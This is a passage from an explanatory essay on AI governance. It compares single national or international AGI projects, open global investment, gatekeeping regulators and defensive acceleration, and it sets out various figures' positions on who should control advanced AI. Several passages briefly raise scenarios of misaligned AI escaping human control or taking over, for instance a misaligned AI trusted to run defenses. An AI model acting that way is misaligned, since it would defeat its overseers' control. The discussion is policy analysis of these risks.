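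Separate companies also do little to protect against an autocracy that overtakes all of them, which is one of nonplus's two largest routes. A merger might not help much either, since Hadshar and Davidson doubt that it would significantly raise the chance of the United States building AGI first, given how they expect China to respond.

The other large route needs only one willing company. If each of five companies independently had a 10% chance of agreeing to help a president seize power, there would be a 41% chance that at least one agreed. Having more companies therefore makes it easier for the president to find help. But the other four would have comparable systems and strong reasons to expose the plot, while a president who won over a single national project would face no rival companies. Whether five companies are safer than one depends mostly on how often the other four could stop a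 plot.

If one company pulled far ahead, others might not be able to stop it. An intelligence explosion could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world completely, even if the race had begun with many competitors. Hadshar and Davidson say they are very concerned about this but think there are many ways to prevent it. Outside overseers could watch how the leader trains and uses its AI. The law could require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell other AGI projects the weights of any model that used a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

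The rule about weights would limit the lead however fast the field was moving. Competitors could buy models about a year behind the leader's best if its effective compute grew tenfold in a year, or about a month behind if the same growth took a month. Hadshar and Davidson think that measures like these could make the risk of a decisive advantage very low if governments implemented them well, although the leader would still be hugely powerful. The rule would reduce safety by giving more groups the weights of powerful models. It also works only if other projects exist to buy the weights, so a single Western project could not rely on it.

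People could also lose power without a plot or a dominant project. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation. As AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people, companies and governments will be pressed to use it, and those that resist will lose out. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Because competition drives this process, having more developers could speed it up.

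The result might be rule by a few or a world that no human really controls. Hadshar describes the first possibility in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Elections continue, and voters choose whichever candidate offers them the most material benefits. They are happy with the arrangement because they are getting rich, but a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. Those oligarchs could own several competing AI companies, so distributed development protects better against a sudden coup by one project than against a gradual transfer of power to a small class of owners.

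### Safeguards inside a single project

A single project could give up some of its power. Hadshar and Davidson suggest letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them. The project could be required to reveal what its AI can do and how it assessed the risks. The law could limit its ties with the government and restrict its rights to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. A stricter version would limit the project to initial training and safety testing, and require it to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies.

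All of these measures need someone to enforce them, perhaps against a project that has become more powerful than the enforcer.

| Safeguard | Who might enforce it | How a dominant project could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Access for outside companies | The companies, through a court or regulator | Give them weaker models than it uses itself |
| Transparency about abilities and risks | Independent inspectors | Hide its best systems |
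| Limits on money, media and lobbying | Courts and the legislature | Get its allies in government to exempt it |

When there are several developers, a company that cuts off its customers loses them to a rival. If there were only one project, access to its models would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", as Hadshar and Davidson put it, and the project's leaders could change the policy. Companies that sold its models would have little leverage to object, because they would have no other supplier. They would be safer if they held their own copies of the weights, which the project could not take away by switching off a service, but the project could still refuse to give them the next model.

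Inspectors would need their own experts and probably advanced AI to help check the work of millions of AI systems. After a merger, the project would employ most of the experts and own the best AI, so the inspectors might have to use its models to inspect it. They could also be too slow. In an interview with Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, Hadshar says that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds and levels of ability, and may not work against vast numbers of fast AI workers. If AI packed ten years of progress into one, the world would change as much during a year-long lawsuit as it did over the past decade.

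The legal limits have a similar weakness. Courts rely on the executive branch to carry out their rulings, and the executive branch would be the project's partner or owner. A legislature can cut the project's budget, which is a strong threat as long as the project needs the money. Restricting the project from earning its own income is therefore one of the most useful limits, but the restriction has to be in place before the project can do without public funds.

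Existing commitments give little reason to expect strong enforcement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" pledge at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the pledge leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish violations. With several companies, rivals and customers can partly make up for the missing regulator, but a single project with the same pledge would be accountable mainly to itself.

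Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties and sharing frontier systems with several groups. A single project could adopt all three. If a legislature, the courts and independent auditors each had their own copy of a recent model, they could better enforce the other two safeguards. But Davidson and colleagues also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers, and a single project would make this impossible within the West. Even if ten companies sold their own versions of its model, a secret loyalty in the original could survive in all of them.

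Other countries might be the only enforcers that the project did not supply or employ. *AGI and World Government* suggests that they could demand access to the model weights by threatening to go to war or to withhold parts needed to make advanced chips. Threatening war is dangerous, and both threats would stop working once the project could defend itself and make its own chips. The next section discusses sharing control among several governments from the start, which would make such threats less necessary.

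### Hadshar and Davidson's verdict

After weighing racing, security and power concentration, Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralizing Western AGI development is "probably net bad" because of the risks from concentrated power. They stress that this is very uncertain, and their firmest advice is that nobody should be very confident that centralizing would be good. They have not seen a plan for a single project whose safeguards come close to being robust enough, and they doubt that the benefits, such as less racing within the West, would make up for this.

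Their judgment about the size of each risk is probably the easiest to dispute. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they note is lower than many people's estimates. Suppose a merger would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a quarter but add five percentage points to the risk of a lasting tyranny, and that both outcomes are equally bad. Someone who put the takeover risk at 8% would expect the merger to reduce it by only two points, and should oppose the merger. Someone who put it at 40% would expect a reduction of ten points and should support the merger, even if the two agreed completely about how dangerous the project's leaders would be.

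The verdict also depends on more than one project being able to protect its weights well enough to keep world-ending technologies from spreading. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the American government could not secure several projects, but they say they are not security experts. The verdict depends, too, on regulation being able to restrain racing among Western companies. That looks less likely now than when they published the note in 2024, because the licensing and testing bills before Congress are still only proposals.

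The argument about China could also be wrong. If China lacked the computing power to respond, or if the American merger went unusually smoothly, centralizing could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for safety work. Someone might also design safeguards that a dominant project could not escape, which would remove most of the objection to centralizing.

Someone who accepts the verdict about typical projects might still have to choose between unusual ones. For example, a well-run single project could be politically achievable when the only alternative was several badly regulated companies. Hadshar and Davidson think that how well either arrangement is carried out matters much more than the number of projects, so they would rather improve both than campaign for one. They also suspect that the good versions tend to be achievable together, because both depend on a competent American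 government. If Congress can't write effective rules for five companies, it may not be able to write them for a single project either.

Hadshar and Davidson do not think centralization is inevitable. If it were, the verdict would also have little practical use, and the best course would be to start early and design the project well. Rising training costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and still make a profit. Antitrust law discourages monopolies, and a government that wants AGI for national security can hire private companies, as it does for other defense work. They concede that they are not close to the American government and that it may become clearer with time whether centralization is inevitable.

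## Arrangements between a single controller and open release

Most detailed proposals for governing advanced AI fall between a single unchecked project and open weights for everyone. Under these proposals, different bodies train models, approve them and decide who gets access. For instance, a government could run the only training project, but a board of outside experts could veto any new model. The proposals differ mainly in who makes decisions, who can veto them and who owns the models.

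### A national project with a safety board

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how to make a centralized US government AGI project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the government should pursue one. The government would control the project and could use private contractors. It might not need to nationalize the AI companies. The Defense Production Act gives the president some control over scarce supplies, and a government that claimed most of the computing power could in effect end frontier training elsewhere, though whether the act permits this is contested.

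The main check would be a civilian-led board of technical experts with power from Congress to forbid a larger training run or the use of a new model inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing it like the board that oversees American nuclear weapons facilities. That board has up to five members, whom the president chooses and the Senate confirms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Unlike that board, which can only make recommendations, the AGI board would cast binding votes.

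The board would vote before training began, after the first stage of training, before anyone in the project used the model, and before the model got access to new systems or data. Before each vote, the technical team must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead is acceptably safe. Approval would require a supermajority. If that meant two-thirds, a five-member board would need four votes. In the earlier voting model, requiring four of five votes was the best rule when a bad decision loses 5 to 150 times what a good one gains.

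Stopping would be much easier than continuing. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cable to stop the line. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the board would decide when to resume. The president could also order a halt. A separate team, perhaps at a national laboratory, would develop ways to verify an international agreement to slow AI, so that the government could change course if safe development proved impossible.

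### Projects shared by several governments

If several governments share a project, the people who can refuse will not all answer to the same voters. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, from a series by William MacAskill, proposes a project modeled on Intelsat, the treaty organization through which countries built a global satellite network together. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later.

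One or more companies would develop the AI under contract, but the organization would own it. Members would forbid very large training runs outside the project unless the organization approved them and could check that the resulting AI would not meaningfully automate AI research. Countries that stayed out but respected the limit would get a share of the profits and could buy access to some models. Countries that broke it would lose all AI-related trade.

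The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes, which the nine founders could just reach with their combined 67%.

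The American position could be stronger than these figures suggest, because companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought 22 of the 23 points on sale, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 78 votes, or two-thirds, and could make major decisions alone too. In Forethought's summary of the plan, major decisions also require the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, which would prevent this. The draft treaty at the end of the same article leaves that requirement out, so under its terms America's allies could lose their veto.

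Forethought expects a coalition to resist dictatorship better than a single democracy, partly because few democratic leaders want to be dictators. If one in ten did, and their wishes were independent, the chance that at least six of nine leaders did would be about 1 in 16,000. The chance would still be one in ten for decisions that the United States could make alone.

The plan also has physical safeguards. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centers, and each country would hold only part of the encrypted model weights. Forethought thinks the United States might reject the kill switches. A milder version would let each founding country destroy only the chips it owned. The arrangement would be temporary, with a permanent one due by 2045 or within five years of AGI, whichever came first.

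Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a looser partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. He models it on the F-35 fighter program, in which Lockheed Martin led the work and allied governments shared the cost. A country's contribution determined how much technology it received, which contracts it could bid for and how soon it got its aircraft. The AI partnership would begin with a pilot project, grow if that went well, and only later absorb the remaining Western projects.

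Companies and investors would share the profits, which Belfield thinks is the most likely way to get their willing help. Allied governments could withhold what the project needs, such as Dutch chipmaking machines. Belfield doubts they could build a rival project, since the East Asian allies depend on the United States for defense.

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse, second for security, behind the national project, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, and they don't include the size of the gaps. The gaps matter because a project that was slightly safer but far less likely to happen might not be worth campaigning for.

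### Companies that the whole world can own

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI development to one or more companies, but letting people and governments everywhere buy shares in them. He thinks this roughly describes the present situation, so the proposal is partly an argument against nationalization.

Managers and directors would run each company. The host government, probably the United States, could block a dangerous product or stop the development of more advanced models until they met safety standards. In return, it would promise not to nationalize the company, impose special taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Other governments could vote their shares and refuse to let the company operate on their territory.

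To make the American promise credible, the company could keep some data centers and model weights abroad. It could also give several foreign governments digital keys and design its American data centers to shut down unless enough of those governments kept sending approval. The company could set the threshold so that no single country could shut the data centers down but any two-thirds of the countries could.

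Bostrom argues that global stock ownership would be more inclusive than a US national project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. A national project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, while he estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global stock ownership.

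That comparison treats a share of ownership as a share of influence, but the two can differ. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 99% of the shares were in the lowest class and 1% in the highest, the owners of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. He says that both profits and votes should ideally be widely spread, but also suggests that founders and other key parties could receive the shares with the most votes.

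The proposal does not specify how many companies there should be. If competition looked too dangerous, the government could license only one company and still let the world invest in it. Open investment is therefore compatible with both centralized and distributed development.

### Rival developers under one gatekeeper

A government can also require companies to get permission to train and release models without changing who owns the companies. Belfield describes how this could develop in steps. Companies would first have to notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually get approval before training. Regulators would also decide whether each finished model was safe enough to release. A company that refused to cooperate would not be allowed to gather the chips it needed.

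Mandatory testing is a much weaker control than the power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI, the federal testing center, must evaluate models before release but cannot block them. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. An understaffed agency that missed its deadlines would therefore provide little protection, however good its tests were.

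The three main bills before the US Congress in December 2026 go further. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Status on December 4 | Who tests models | Conditions for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside the companies | Must meet government safety standards |
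| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill | Independent organizations | Needs the regulator's approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | House bill without Republican backing | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a model |

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. Beyer said in a statement from Jacobs's office that they were still seeking advice on the text. The draft includes a power to limit the growth of AI capabilities, which is close to what the signers of the July statement on pacing wanted governments to have. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halts almost as soon as the act became law, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If the act became law in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. Until then, the secretary could halt models but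 would have little of the new testing system to help decide which ones to halt.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The FRONTIER Act is older. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed the original, H.R. 9925, in July with the support of the Democrat Lori Trahan. Trahan has since revised it and is still talking to Obernolte, who has not formally joined the new version.

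None of the three would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft by Senate negotiators that would have overridden them. Two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked senators to preserve state laws and to have the government, rather than the companies, set binding standards. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the revised FRONTIER Act meets the first request but not the second. With state laws preserved, a state could still act if the federal regulator were too lenient, but more officials could also block something useful.

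No bill is close to passing. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The next Congress may be more willing to act. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto, however, would take 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if every member voted. Congress has not decided whether to create a special AI committee, which some incoming committee leaders oppose because it would take over part of their work.

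### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, focuses on which technologies people build rather than who controls them. His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers. His examples include air filtration, early detection of epidemics, secure software and tools that help people judge what is true.

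Buterin's reasoning is partly political. He argues that people who can easily defend themselves can stay free, and gives the example of Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, people need a strong authority to protect them, and that authority may oppress them. If he is right, better defenses would reduce the need to restrict access to AI, and so the power someone must hold to enforce the restrictions.

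This plan needs no owner or central decision-maker. Governments, charities and companies could each pay for defensive work, and anyone could use the results. But it gives nobody the power to stop a dangerous model. In a 2025 follow-up, Buterin acknowledged that defenses might not be ready in time and suggested requiring large AI chips to get weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. In an emergency, withholding the signatures could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

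The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so the three bodies could not stop one country's chips while leaving a favored country's running. This makes the brake much less useful to a would-be dictator than an ordinary license, which an official can give to one company and deny to another. It also means that the three bodies could not stop a single reckless developer without stopping everyone else.

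### The designs compared

| Design | Number of projects | Who can stop a release | Pressure to race | Breadth of access | What prevents abuse by the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project with a safety board | One in the country | The board or the president | Low at home, high with China | Whatever the government allows | Binding votes and audits, on technical safety only |
| International project of democracies | One among the members | The United States, or enough other members | Low among members | Members, and others in good standing | Two-thirds votes, split weights, kill switches |
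| Allied public-private partnership | One, after a pilot | The partner governments, under rules not yet set | Low among allies | Partners first, according to contribution | Several governments and investors |
| Open global investment | One or several | The company or the host government | Low with one company, higher with several | Paying customers, unless the host restricts sales | Company and government check each other |
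| Rival developers under a gatekeeper | Several | The regulator | High, unless the regulator limits the pace | Customers, after approval | Courts, Congress, states and rival companies |
| Defensive acceleration | Any number | Nobody, except through the emergency brake | Mostly unchanged | Wide | No controller, and a brake that stops everyone |

The entries under racing depend on the rules holding. China could affect all of them, since every design except Buterin's brake mainly binds the United States and countries that choose to join.

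### The main weakness of each design

The national project's board would judge whether an AI was technically safe, but the government would decide what to use it for. Hastings-Woodhouse excludes the risk of concentrated power from the proposal's scope. The audits and staff halts could catch a misaligned system, but they were not designed to catch a leader who used an obedient AI in a coup.

The hardest problem for the international project is countries that stay outside. Bostrom notes that the Soviet Union answered Intelsat by creating a rival, Intersputnik. China might prefer its own project to a small share in one where the United States can block every major decision. The threat to cut off chips and trade would be strong while the project's founders and Taiwan controlled the supply of advanced chips, but would weaken as China learned to make its own.

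Leaders could also use the kill switches by mistake. If any one leader could act alone, and each had a 5% chance per year of doing so mistakenly, the project would face a 37% annual chance of a mistaken shutdown. Requiring several leaders to agree would prevent most mistakes but make it harder to shut the project down in a real emergency. Forethought is unsure about the plan. Its author worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power, and has become more hesitant since first writing it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment.

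Slow decisions would probably be the biggest problem for Belfield's partnership. He admits that the F-35 program is notorious for delays and cost overruns. A late fighter is still useful, but an AI project that fell a year behind might lose the lead that was supposed to give it time for safety work. His case also depends on training costs continuing to rise. If better algorithms let small groups train frontier models cheaply, governments would have less reason to pool their money and less ability to keep others out.

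Open global investment relies on the host government keeping its promise when breaking it would be most tempting. An event at Nvidia, already a publicly traded company, shows how much a president can influence a company without owning any of it. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, and the board said it did not intend to bring him back. The board reinstated him 11 days after he left, following pressure from President Trump and Vice President Vance, according to Lau and colleagues.

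Bostrom also warns that if AI advances very quickly, regulations will not keep up, so the company and the government may need to work unusually closely together. That would weaken their ability to check each other, which is one of the main advantages he claims for the design over a national project.

A common gatekeeper may come to serve the companies it regulates, which economists call regulatory capture. The United States has only about five frontier developers, and they know far more about their models than any official does and also help write the rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might have made dangerous models legally harder to block than they are now. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state AI laws that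 passed mostly matched what the industry was already doing, while stricter bills failed.

The Commerce Department, where all three federal bills would put the new regulator, already decides which AI chips companies may sell to China. Huang lobbied the administration for months before it agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues describe a *New York Times* investigation that found some of the approved companies had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military. Nvidia says it has since halted the shipments. Lobbying does not prove capture, but the new regulator would face similar pressure from companies with as much at stake.

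Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would be harder for companies to influence than private auditors who depended on those companies for business. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that government testing could also be faster because there are so few developers. But government testing would give more power to officials, who could delay or refuse approval to punish a company they disliked. Courts could correct this, though perhaps only after the company had fallen months behind its rivals.

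Defensive acceleration can be combined with any of the other designs, but it is risky on its own because physical defenses such as air filters may arrive long after the models they are meant to guard against. Better locks and vaccines would also do little against a misaligned AI that its owners had trusted to run the defenses.

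## Why people with similar risk estimates reach opposite conclusions

How much people fear AI doesn't reliably predict which of these designs they support. In March 2024, Elon Musk put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10% or 20%. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research underlies modern AI, told Australia's ABC in July 2023 that he saw a roughly 20% chance of catastrophe. Amodei said at an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Scott Alexander wrote in March 2023 that he put the chance of human extinction at around 33%.

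The estimates are for slightly different events, but they are close enough that it is puzzling that the four men's recommendations differ so much. Musk founded an organization to spread AI widely, and Alexander thought the plan might destroy the world. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to stay ahead of authoritarian countries, while Bengio wants treaties and public laboratories.

### The 2015 argument over OpenAI

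Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would share its work. Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread* reproduces part of their interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Musk described two schools of thought, one favoring many AIs and the other a few, and said "we think probably many is good". He hoped each person's AI would be an extension of that person's will, as email and phone apps already are, instead of a large central intelligence separate from everyone.

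Levy asked whether this would also empower Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most people are good and that many AIs would work together to stop the occasional bad actor. He said that if there were only one very powerful AI and it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands, nothing could counteract it. Their case therefore depended on other AIs being able to contain a dangerous one, as in the earlier example where several projects' systems could together stop one misaligned AI.

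Alexander replied within days in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). He imagined reformers in 1920 who fear that one country will monopolize the atomic bomb, so they invent a bomb that anyone can build from car parts and send the instructions to every household. This prevents the monopoly, but a bomb that isn't built exactly right destroys half the planet, and humanity is dead within a week.

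His main argument was about a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes his methods before he has finished testing, Dr. Amoral can use them immediately, so openness would let the least careful developer determine how soon AI is deployed.

Alexander conceded that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, because the world would then have many roughly equal AIs and the main question would be who controlled them. He worried about a "hard takeoff", in which AI might go from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond human intelligence in a month. That would leave little time to give everyone an AI, and researchers could learn little about the stronger system from testing the weaker one.

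He also asked what disaster OpenAI was trying to prevent. He argued that if a company monopolized AI, the government could break it up, and if someone used AI to become a quarter as powerful as the government, officials would probably notice and act. They would fail only if AI advanced too quickly for them to respond, and he thought openness was most dangerous in that situation. He would have preferred constitutional government to Google's founder ruling the world, but he thought the difference mattered far less than extinction. In the earlier takeover and tyranny example, this view amounts to giving t a high value.

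The weakest part of this reply is that it relies on government as the check, since the person using AI to take power might be a president or dictator.

Other replies challenged the idea that anyone could be Dr. Amoral. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the first human-level AI would depend on large-scale computing, and was more afraid of big secret projects. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, thought complete openness and complete secrecy were both bad. She suggested that developers might publish the code that defines an AI's objective but not the code that pursues it, so outsiders could check the objective without being able to copy the system. This would work less well for today's models, since their behavior comes mostly from training and nobody can determine it by reading the code.

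Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepted much of Alexander's argument. In an early email, he wrote that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware (Willison, 2024). He expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. Musk replied "Yup", but in February 2023 he complained that OpenAI had become a closed, profit-maximizing company that Microsoft effectively controlled (Fortune, 2023).

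So far, Musk's assumption about speed has held up better than Alexander's. AI has improved over years, and several companies have stayed within months of each other. Hibbard was also right that training the best systems would require enormous computing power. But if AI begins to automate its own development, progress could still become as fast as Alexander feared.

### Positions since 2024

In an August 2026 interview, Altman said he still worries that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI while everyone else loses their say. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, reports that Altman also fears AI escaping human control. But he thinks people frightened of this may want to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", which could produce that concentration of control. Wheatley thinks Altman was referring to Amodei.

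Altman and Amodei may also disagree about what counts as a good outcome. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity should eventually hand some authority to superintelligent AI if this can be done safely. Amodei has said that people will want to turn over life-critical decisions to AI, but he also sees many cases where they should stay in charge even if they make worse choices. An Anthropic spokesperson pointed out that he has often advocated human control. Altman said in November that he wants people to have "agency over the future". Some highly centralized futures would be failures to someone with Altman's view but could be successes to someone who would welcome government by a wise AI.

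Fear of tyranny is central to Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He ranks the actors that might use AI to seize power: first the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centers, and finally AI companies, including his own. He would still arm democracies with AI, because he thinks only comparably powerful AI can defend against an autocracy's drones, hacking and propaganda.

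Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead a small nonprofit that studies AI risk, think nobody should build superintelligence. In their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that anyone who built it with methods like today's would lose control of it and everyone would die. They want an international treaty that requires monitoring of the most powerful chips and bans research toward superintelligence. The treaty would completely centralize authority over superintelligence development in order to prevent it.

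In *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and argued that it should. The writer Ramez Naam reached the opposite conclusion in July 2026. *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam, 2026) argues for a "Plural" world, in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI, over a "Singleton" world, with one superintelligence built by supposedly trustworthy people. Naam uses "singleton" more narrowly than Bostrom, whose definition need not involve an AI.

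The table gives the premise that each position depends on most. The probabilities come from the statements above, and some date from other years.

| Person | Published probability | Who should hold advanced AI | Main premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2015 | 10–20%, end of humanity (2024) | Many people | Many AIs can contain a bad one |
| Alexander, 2015 | About 33%, extinction (2023) | Careful developers who don't share everything | One careless developer is enough |
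| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | None in the essays | A US government project | The leader wins, so an accountable government should lead |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Near certainty if anyone builds it with current methods | Nobody | One failure is enough, and any attempt would fail |
| Amodei, January 2026 | 25%, "really, really badly" (2025) | Companies in democracies, under common rules | Authoritarian rivals can't be persuaded to stop |
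| Naam, July 2026 | None | Almost everyone | Tyranny is the proven danger |
| Altman, August 2026 | None in the interview | People in general | Fear of AI may lead to control by a few |
| Bengio, October 2026 | About 20%, catastrophe (2023) | Public laboratories, under treaties | Rivals can be stopped, and no current developer is ready |

Naam only partly belongs in this comparison, since he thinks the fear of runaway AI rests on unproven assumptions. He and Alexander disagree about the size of the risk as well as the remedy.

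In the urn model, the case for having fewer projects is strongest when the risk from each project is moderate, and weaker when it is very low or very high. Merging five projects into one cuts the total risk by 4 percentage points if each project has a 1% risk, by 53 points (from 86% to 33%) if each has a 33% risk, and by only one point if each has a 99% risk. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares therefore has little reason to want a merger, while someone with Alexander's estimate could have a very strong one.

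### Amodei and Bengio on whether rivals can be stopped

Amodei and Bengio fear much the same things. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) lists destruction by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones and loss of control to rogue AI, and Amodei's essay discusses all three. Both men and Altman addressed the UN Security Council in the fall of 2026, and Bengio described the other two speeches as very similar to his own.

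Neither of them wants unrestricted open weights for the most capable models. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said that open models help safety researchers, including his own group, and have the political advantage of sharing power. But he thought nobody could keep bad actors from using an open model with dangerous abilities.

They disagree mainly about rivals. Amodei argued in January that if every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to enforce a ban or persuade them to stop. He wanted to deny China advanced chips to give democracies a lead of a few years, part of which they could spend on safety. He has since proposed an agreement to slow down, which would begin among companies and democracies, but he still rejects a pause.

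Bengio wants controls like those on nuclear weapons. In September 2026, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that he wanted treaties and democratic safeguards. The next month, he joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, he also offers a backup plan in case regulation fails, arguing that the stakes justify one even if catastrophe is unlikely.

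Suppose, with invented figures, that Amodei and Bengio agreed on the following risks of catastrophe: 5% if an international agreement to slow down holds, 35% if the democracies slow down and a rival breaks the agreement, and 20% if they stay ahead without one. If q is the chance that the agreement holds, seeking it is better when

5q + 35(1 − q) < 20

Seeking an agreement is less risky than racing when q is above 50%. Someone who thought q was 70% would expect a 14% risk from seeking an agreement and would prefer it to the race, while someone who thought q was 30% would expect a 26% risk and would prefer to stay ahead, even though the two agreed about every outcome.

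Bengio and Amodei also disagree about what winning the race would be worth. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an October appeal to AI researchers, Bengio writes that no company is prepared to build AI safely, and neither is the United States or China. If he is right, an American victory could end in the same loss of control as a Chinese one. Amodei thinks there is now a good chance that safety research will succeed in time. If the risk of staying ahead were 30% instead of 20%, seeking an agreement would be better whenever q was above 17%. Bengio's view that developers are unprepared is therefore a reason to try even a fairly unreliable treaty.

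Bengio's historical example gives his position limited support. He recalls that in 1946 the United States, then the only country with the atomic bomb, proposed international control of it, and that the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. He presents this as a choice people could have made differently. The failure could equally support Amodei's doubts, since countries that already have competitive developers would have to agree to a treaty on AI. Better ways to inspect data centers would raise q, which should bring the two men's views closer together.

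### Aschenbrenner and Naam on how to prevent tyranny

Aschenbrenner and Naam both want to prevent tyranny. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give whoever had it an overwhelming military advantage, so he wanted the United States and its allies to get it before China. He didn't think a startup could protect its secrets from Chinese spies. He also warned that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and preferred a military-style chain of command under elected leaders, with courts and Congress as checks.

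Naam thinks concentrating AI in anyone's hands is the danger. He attributes some of the last century's greatest catastrophes to too much power in the hands of one person, government or group, and argues that plural societies have been more resilient and have done more for people's freedom. He expects accidents and malicious use in a plural world, as with earlier technologies, but thinks people who consider AI too dangerous for such a world should have to provide extremely strong evidence.

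Much of their disagreement is about whether a lead in AI would be decisive. Each figure below is an invented probability of a lasting tyranny, foreign or domestic.

| | Lead is decisive | Lead is not decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Government project | 20% | 15% |
| Many projects with wide access | 30% | 5% |

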